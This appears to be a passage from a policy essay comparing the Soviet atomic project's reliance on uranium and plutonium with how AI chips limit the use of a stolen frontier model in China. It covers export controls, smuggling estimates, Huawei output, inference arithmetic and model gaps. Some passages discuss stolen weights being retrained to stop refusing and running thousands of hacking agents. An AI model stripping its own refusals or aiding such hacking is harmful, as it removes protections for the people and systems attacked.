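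The claim that denial drove the Soviet Union into Saxony and Bohemia is only partly convincing. Denial left the Soviet Union with few other places to look, and made it worth employing so many people at Wismut. But even without it, Stalin would hardly have relied on Belgian ore while his army occupied a famous uranium district. If the Congo agreement was the model for the Soviet one with Czechoslovakia, the Trust influenced Soviet policy mainly by showing how to secure a foreign country's entire output.

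## AI chips as the limit on using a copied model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the file still needs AI chips to use it, just as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it had the American bomb design.

Developers use AI chips to train models and then to run them, which is called inference. In training, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its weights a little at a time until its answers improve. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. In inference, the chips use the finished weights to answer requests, producing each answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

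Somebody who copies a model's weights file gets the result of the training run without paying for it. They can run the model on their own chips and change its behaviour with much less training than the original run took. But they need more chips as they add users or agents, which are instances of the model that work through long tasks on their own. The file also does not contain the training data or the developer's methods, and the holder still needs a large training run to build a successor.

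A developer that has a model's weights still has to pay for computing. Anthropic has the weights of its Claude models, yet it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. That sum covers both training and inference.

Training also demands more of chips than running a model does, so chips that cannot train a successor may still run a copied model well enough. In a report on Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, Epoch AI says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

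### The chips one model needs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides the figures for a worked example. Its model is Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It has a trillion weights, and at half a byte each they take up 500 GB. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, with about 186 GB of fast memory per chip, so the smallest number of chips that can hold the model is

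500 GB ÷ 186 GB = 2.7, or three chips.

Three chips would run the model inefficiently. They have to read the weights from memory to produce each token, and a single reading can serve hundreds of users as easily as one user. Operators therefore spread a copy over more chips and answer many requests together. Longer requests take up more memory and require more reading, because the chips store intermediate results for all the text the model has processed and read them again for each new token.

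Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all 3.4 million GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran only this model. Dividing that total by 48,000 racks gives the estimated output per rack.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all racks, tokens a second | Output of one rack | Agents per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
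| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 |

The last column assumes that each agent writes 35 tokens a second around the clock, the slowest speed Epoch AI allowed for a user. Agents that write software often work with very long texts, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic for them. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs of a closely related model on Nvidia chips. Different inference programs, however, gave results almost five times apart in tests of a single type of Nvidia rack.

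### From a few agents to a national economy

Analysts total different chips by arithmetic speed, in multiples of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. A GB200 or GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If other chips produce as many tokens for their arithmetic speed, one H100-equivalent produces about 700 tokens a second with requests of 25,000 tokens, or 59 with requests of 128,000.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. On these assumptions, it could run 1.6 million agents on the medium-length requests or about 136,000 on the long ones. The site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but it could support a very large programme of research or hacking.

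Serving a whole economy takes far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day. The last row of the next table shows the case where 100 million workers use the model that heavily, with the work spread evenly over 24 hours.

| Use | Output, tokens a second | H100-equivalents, 25,000-token requests | H100-equivalents, 128,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|---|
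| One copy in memory | – | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 agents | 35,000 | 50 | 600 |
| 1 million agents | 35 million | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| 100 million workers | 1.2 billion | 1.6 million | 20 million |

Twenty million H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as the world had at the end of 2025. That figure is too high for workers like Meta's, because at 128,000 tokens a request they would read about five times as many tokens as Meta's employees do. If they read and wrote the same total number of tokens as Meta's employees, they would need around 4 million H100-equivalents.

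The estimates for small fleets may also be too favourable. Most older chips cannot do the 4-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI's calculation relies on, and Huawei's software gets less out of its hardware than Nvidia's does. Developers of the best closed models do not publish how large those models are, and a model five times as large could need roughly five times the chips. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same quality from smaller models, but Epoch AI estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing 3.4-fold.

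### American rules and the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the American government began to require licences for them too. These chips amount to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure understates their usefulness for running a model because the H20 has fast memory.

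In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A January 2026 rule let officials license chips up to that level case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Washington approved licences for ten Chinese companies, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, which gives the same total.

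Few of these chips arrived. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in July. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was holding back imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the US official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China let in the first H200s in August, but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

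On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the three months to 25 October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At $25,000 a chip, roughly what H100s cost in some of the known smuggling cases, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips.

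Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval to enter the mainland. That many would cost about $15 billion, so either Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sales or the number is too high. If the number is right, these chips are a large reserve. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips have already been exported to China.

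### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two separate estimates. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in court cases and press investigations to have left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably sold.

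The first estimate depends heavily on two cases, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. It also depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. But the two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close for such uncertain data. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

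Trade records support the view that the business is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. In one, universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly.

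### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates do not include it. There is no good public estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent this way, but it may be a great deal. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, but does not explain what the signs are. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

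The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It removes a January 2025 export control on model weights that the government had decided not to enforce.

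The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 760 H100s.

Under the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s could run about 1,300 agents on long requests. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a large model or serve a population from abroad, but a tenant can still run a modest number of agents while staying below the limit.

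According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in sales next year. At about $40,000 for a current top chip, that is 1.1 to 1.5 million chips, or around 3 million H100-equivalents. Some of these chips would have served non-Chinese customers, but the forecast still suggests that planned rentals were comparable in size to all the AI chips inside China.

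### Huawei, SMIC and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected sales that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* included a very aggressive scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches that scenario, but even 2 million chips in 2026 would bring Huawei's output to only about 4% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output has grown too.

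Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's next generation of chips. In 2024, Huawei eased this manufacturing limit by buying about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company.

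Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Three companies outside China supply nearly all of it. Before American controls on HBM took effect in January 2025, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each. Huawei's 910C chip uses 128 GB, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and breaks down that year's production as follows.

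| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign HBM, and they provide over two-fifths of the computing power because the 910C is faster. Huawei designed the 950PR around the HBM shortage. It is meant for reading requests, which takes a lot of arithmetic but depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does.

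The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reported that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was only about to start producing a recent type of HBM at the end of October, and that just 20% to 30% of its chips worked. At SK Hynix, a leading Korean supplier, about 70% work. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If none of these chips are made, Huawei's output for 2026 falls to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

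*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei still needs enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the chip. If it has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output by then.

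### Stock and yearly supply

The next table separates the chips China already had from those it gained in 2026, in H100-equivalents. The figure for the legal stock is calculated from Epoch AI's statement that the alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which gives nearly the same figure.

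| Source | Stock at end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.1–1.2 million | – |
| Huawei | Included above | 760,000–880,000 |
| Licensed H200s | – | Up to about 100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | No estimate |
| Total | About 1.9 million (1.4–2.8 million) | At least 0.8–1 million |

The additions would bring the stock to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, not counting chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, the H200s in Hong Kong, or anything rented abroad. Serving the 100 million workers in the example at 25,000 tokens a request would occupy more than half of that stock full-time. If the same workers used long requests, they would need 4 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole stock. Running a million agents on long requests would take about a fifth of the stock. A thousand agents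 would take 600 H100-equivalents, fewer than one of the large internet companies received in H200s alone.

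## How far the uranium comparison applies to AI chips

The Soviet Union had to wait four years for plutonium, but a country that copied an American AI model could start using it much sooner. A 500 GB model takes a little over an hour to send at one gigabit a second, and Chinese data centres already have chips that can run it. Chips would then limit how many people and agents could use the model and how soon the country could train a better one. Much of the writing that compares chips with nuclear material is instead about whether governments could track chips as they track uranium.

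### Published comparisons

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, because both depend on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. Governments already monitor mines, uranium concentrate and enrichment plants, and the paper suggests tracking chips similarly from factory to data centre. It describes the comparison as inexact. Chips carry out a process rather than going through one as uranium does, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors also rely on the radioactivity of uranium and plutonium, and chips emit nothing comparable.

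*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to propose an inspection agency for AI and a Secure Chips Agreement. The United States and its allies would keep strengthening their export controls, which would let them use their control of the chip supply to back the agency. As an example of what inspectors could detect, the paper shows a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station. Nobody could hide a site of that size, but on the figures in the worked example, a thousand agents handling long requests need only four racks of chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room.

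Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that arms control has managed before. Inspectors would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and states would need to set up an incomplete system early so they could close its gaps quickly later. Baker was considering AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, so the conclusion is less reassuring for a copied model, which someone else has already trained.

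In January 2026, as Washington was preparing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said of such sales, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The analogy is poor because a bomb is a finished weapon, while an H200 can also be used to rank videos or translate letters. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a more useful claim from the same interview, that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips. If that is right, China could not easily replace chips it couldn't buy. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from controls on them, though Nvidia is also one of its major investors.

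Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the opposite interest. According to Fortune (2025), he sharply criticised the controls on the day Nvidia announced a $4.5 billion loss on H20 chips it could no longer sell to China.

American officials now aim to deny access to computing itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the full text of the November rule on rented chips, says the rule is meant to prevent the training and running of advanced models. The dangers it names include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft".

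### Reactors rather than ore

If a chip is compared to a machine, the closest Soviet equivalent is Reactor A. The reactor steadily turned uranium into plutonium, much as a chip turns electricity and requests into tokens. In both cases, throughput matters more than any single day's output. Electricity and data take the place of uranium, and China can get both at home.

Chip controls resemble the American embargo on vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel more than they resemble the purchase of Congolese ore. That embargo had no visible effect on Soviet production of uranium metal. But chips are much harder to replace than pumps, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

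The Soviet Union made up for poor ore by using more miners. Huawei similarly makes up for slower processors by using more of them, but each additional processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Adding workers also doesn't enable older machines to print finer circuits.

Another difference is that the American lead in bombs shrank from about 170:1 in 1949 to about 10:1 in 1953, whereas Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei to grow until 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory. Groves's forecasting record is a reason to be cautious about such predictions.

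### Stockpiles and domestic production

Captured German uranium oxide supplied the Soviet metalworks until the mines grew. By the end of 1947, the mines under Soviet control had produced twice as much uranium as the captured stock contained. Huawei has likewise relied on a stockpile of foreign memory, but the replacement is arriving more slowly, and the stockpile will probably run out before Chinese companies can make such memory in volume.

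Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, whereas the plutonium that Plant V made in 1949 would have stayed usable for decades. An owner who cannot buy newer chips falls further behind each year, even if none of the old ones are lost.

The Chinese government would almost certainly have pursued a domestic chip supply without American export controls, just as Stalin would have mined Saxony even if Belgian ore had been for sale. It held back even the H200s that the United States had licensed, to protect its own chipmakers. Critics say the controls push China into building its own industry, and Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia do need another supplier. But the controls probably affect how many customers Huawei has more than whether the government supports it.

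### One copy and a million agents

RDS-1 would not have worked with half of its plutonium, but a copied model with half of the chips still serves about half as many users. The next table compares the smallest useful amount with the amount needed for a large programme, using the Soviet order for 20 bombs a year and the worked example's figures for long requests.

| | Smallest useful amount | Large programme | Ratio |
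|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 6.4 kg for one bomb | 155 kg a year for 20 bombs | 24 |
| H100-equivalents | 8 for one copy | 600,000 for a million agents | 75,000 |

Soviet planners had to build nearly a full-sized industry to get one bomb. Someone with a copied model can start with eight chips, enough to run about a dozen agents at best, and add more chips as they become available. Because use of the model can grow gradually rather than begin on a single date, the chip supply can set the pace for particular uses but not for the theft as a whole.

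The holder of a copied model can also take chips from other work. No Soviet industry had plutonium to spare in 1945, whereas Chinese internet companies have large numbers of chips that they use to recommend products and videos. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A data centre that rents chips to a shopping company for recommendations may struggle to tell whether the company is also running a copied model on them at night.

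The Soviet Union also could not rent time in a foreign reactor. The United States has gradually extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since November 2023, and the November rule extended the controls to rented chips.

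Renting below the new rule's threshold is also cheap. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German AI website, puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a still newer chip. At that price, which is probably too high for a B200, a year's use of the largest unlicensed amount would cost

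330 chips × 8,760 hours × $7.19 = $20.8 million.

This would pay for around 1,300 agents on long requests, at $16,000 each. A government that had stolen a model could easily afford it, and might rent similar amounts in several places.

Better software lowers the threshold further. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion weights and says its new design performs as well as models with two to three trillion. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.4 fits on three GB200s. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, needs eight. Z.ai has an incentive to overstate its model's performance, but even a smaller saving would matter when chips are scarce. The Soviet project could not make a comparable improvement before its first test because its designers could not risk changing the American bomb design.

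### How far Chinese models trail

A theft can save no more time than it would have taken Chinese developers to reach the same level themselves. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and hacking.

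Kimi K3 upset these estimates. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see. In a broader ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in which only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed higher. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, whose report on the model was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

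The choice of method explains some of the disagreement. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models only every few weeks or months, and that two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can measure the delay from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, from the American model just below it, or between two fitted trend lines. Fable 5, the better American model, came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so measuring from Fable 5 gives a gap of two to six weeks. This is a minimum, because American developers may have passed Kimi K3's level before June. The trend lines that scaling01 prefers depend less on the date of any one release.

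China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. This figure cannot be converted into a lead in months without knowing how quickly scores are rising, and near the top of a benchmark, models a few per cent apart can be very different.

The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws in tests by CAISI and the British AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. CAISI says its hacking estimate is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. The British institute had earlier placed open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

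One possible reason for the weakness in hacking is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A model trained this way learns least about subjects the better model refuses to discuss, and American developers make their models refuse many requests about hacking. The test results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since Moonshot may have worked less on hacking.

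By late November the outlook for Chinese developers was worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that their models might fall up to nine months behind. Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion weights. Moonshot expected that if it lost all its overseas chips, the interval between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more. If each new Moonshot model were still as close to the American frontier on its release day, a one-year interval would add six months to the gap just before the next release and three months to the average gap. Other Chinese developers could release models during that interval.

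The gap in late 2026 is therefore best put at roughly four to eight months in general ability and probably more in hacking, with some risk that it will widen.

### How chip controls could blunt a theft

A stolen model would help China only briefly, because within four to eight months Chinese developers would have reached its level anyway and American developers would have moved on. To keep up, China would have to steal each new model or train its own. Its chip shortage is greatest in training, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's hardware suggests. According to KIberblick's summary of its reporting, The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in the development of Kimi K3. The November rule is meant to cut off China's access to those chips.

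Even with the same model, the side with more chips can do more. China had nearly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks the capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold a year. If the world's total computing power grows that fast in 2026 and China's grows by half, China's share will fall to about 4%. The rest of the world could then run more than twenty copies of a model for each one in China. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

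The difference would matter most if agents did much of the work of improving AI. Ten times as many agents would speed up research, but by less than ten times, because some experiments have to follow one another and experiments also need chips. The country with more chips would have a better model and more copies of it. A country that stole a model but had fewer chips would be like a Soviet Union that had the drawings for RDS-1 while the Americans were already producing better bombs by the hundred.

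### Why a theft could still pay

Many of the dangers that officials name do not require a large share of the world's chips. A thousand agents searching for software flaws would use about 0.02% of the computing power that China will have at the end of 2026. Even if controls had kept out nine-tenths of that computing power, the rest could still run 500,000 agents on long requests. A tighter limit might reduce the number of Chinese shops and schools with access to the model, but the intelligence services would almost certainly still have it.

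Stolen weights could also remove the weakness in hacking. Whoever has the weights has everything the model learned, including what it refuses to explain to customers, and can train it to stop refusing.

The same holder could distil the model without limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic can block customers who collect too many answers but cannot block somebody who runs the model on their own computers. Each answer is in effect a small import of American computing. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers. One of the people quoted by The Business Times said that safeguards against collecting answers were partly responsible for the delay to GLM-5.5.

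At the rates in the worked example, the roughly 10,000 H200s that one large Chinese internet company has obtained would generate a trillion tokens of training text in two to twenty days, depending on request length. A model five times as large might take five times as long. The number of chips limits the speed here too, but China already has enough for this work.

Controls also give China more reason to steal a model, although they reduce what it can do with a stolen one. If controls widen the gap from six months to twelve, a successful theft saves twelve months instead of six. Anybody who relies on controls to limit the damage from a theft would therefore need to spend more on guarding the weights.

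### Evidence that separates the two views

The disagreement is partly about which harms matter. For economic growth or a race in AI research, what matters is China's computing power relative to everyone else's, and the controls look strong by that measure. For hacking or weapons design, the absolute amount matters, and China passed the necessary amount long ago. Similarly, the first five Soviet bombs could not match an American stockpile of about 300, but they were enough to end the American monopoly.

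The November rule is close to a test of how much Chinese developers depend on foreign computing. If Chinese releases slow down after the February deadline for existing data centres while American ones continue at the same pace, computing was probably limiting them. But American developers tightened their safeguards against distillation in the same months, which could also slow Chinese releases. GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule took effect, so the rule alone cannot explain its delay.

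About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If that number is right, the Chinese government was willing to leave computing power equal to a fifth of the national stock outside the mainland. It evidently thought either that its developers did not need the chips urgently or that Huawei needed the customers more. The developers might well have decided differently, since they had been renting chips in other countries to train their models.

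Memory production in 2027 and 2028 will show whether the shortage lasts. If CXMT and other Chinese makers still cannot produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, controls on large-scale use could remain effective for some time. If they increase production as quickly as Wismut did after finding rich veins, forecasts based on today's supply will be as wrong as the 1947 ore estimates.
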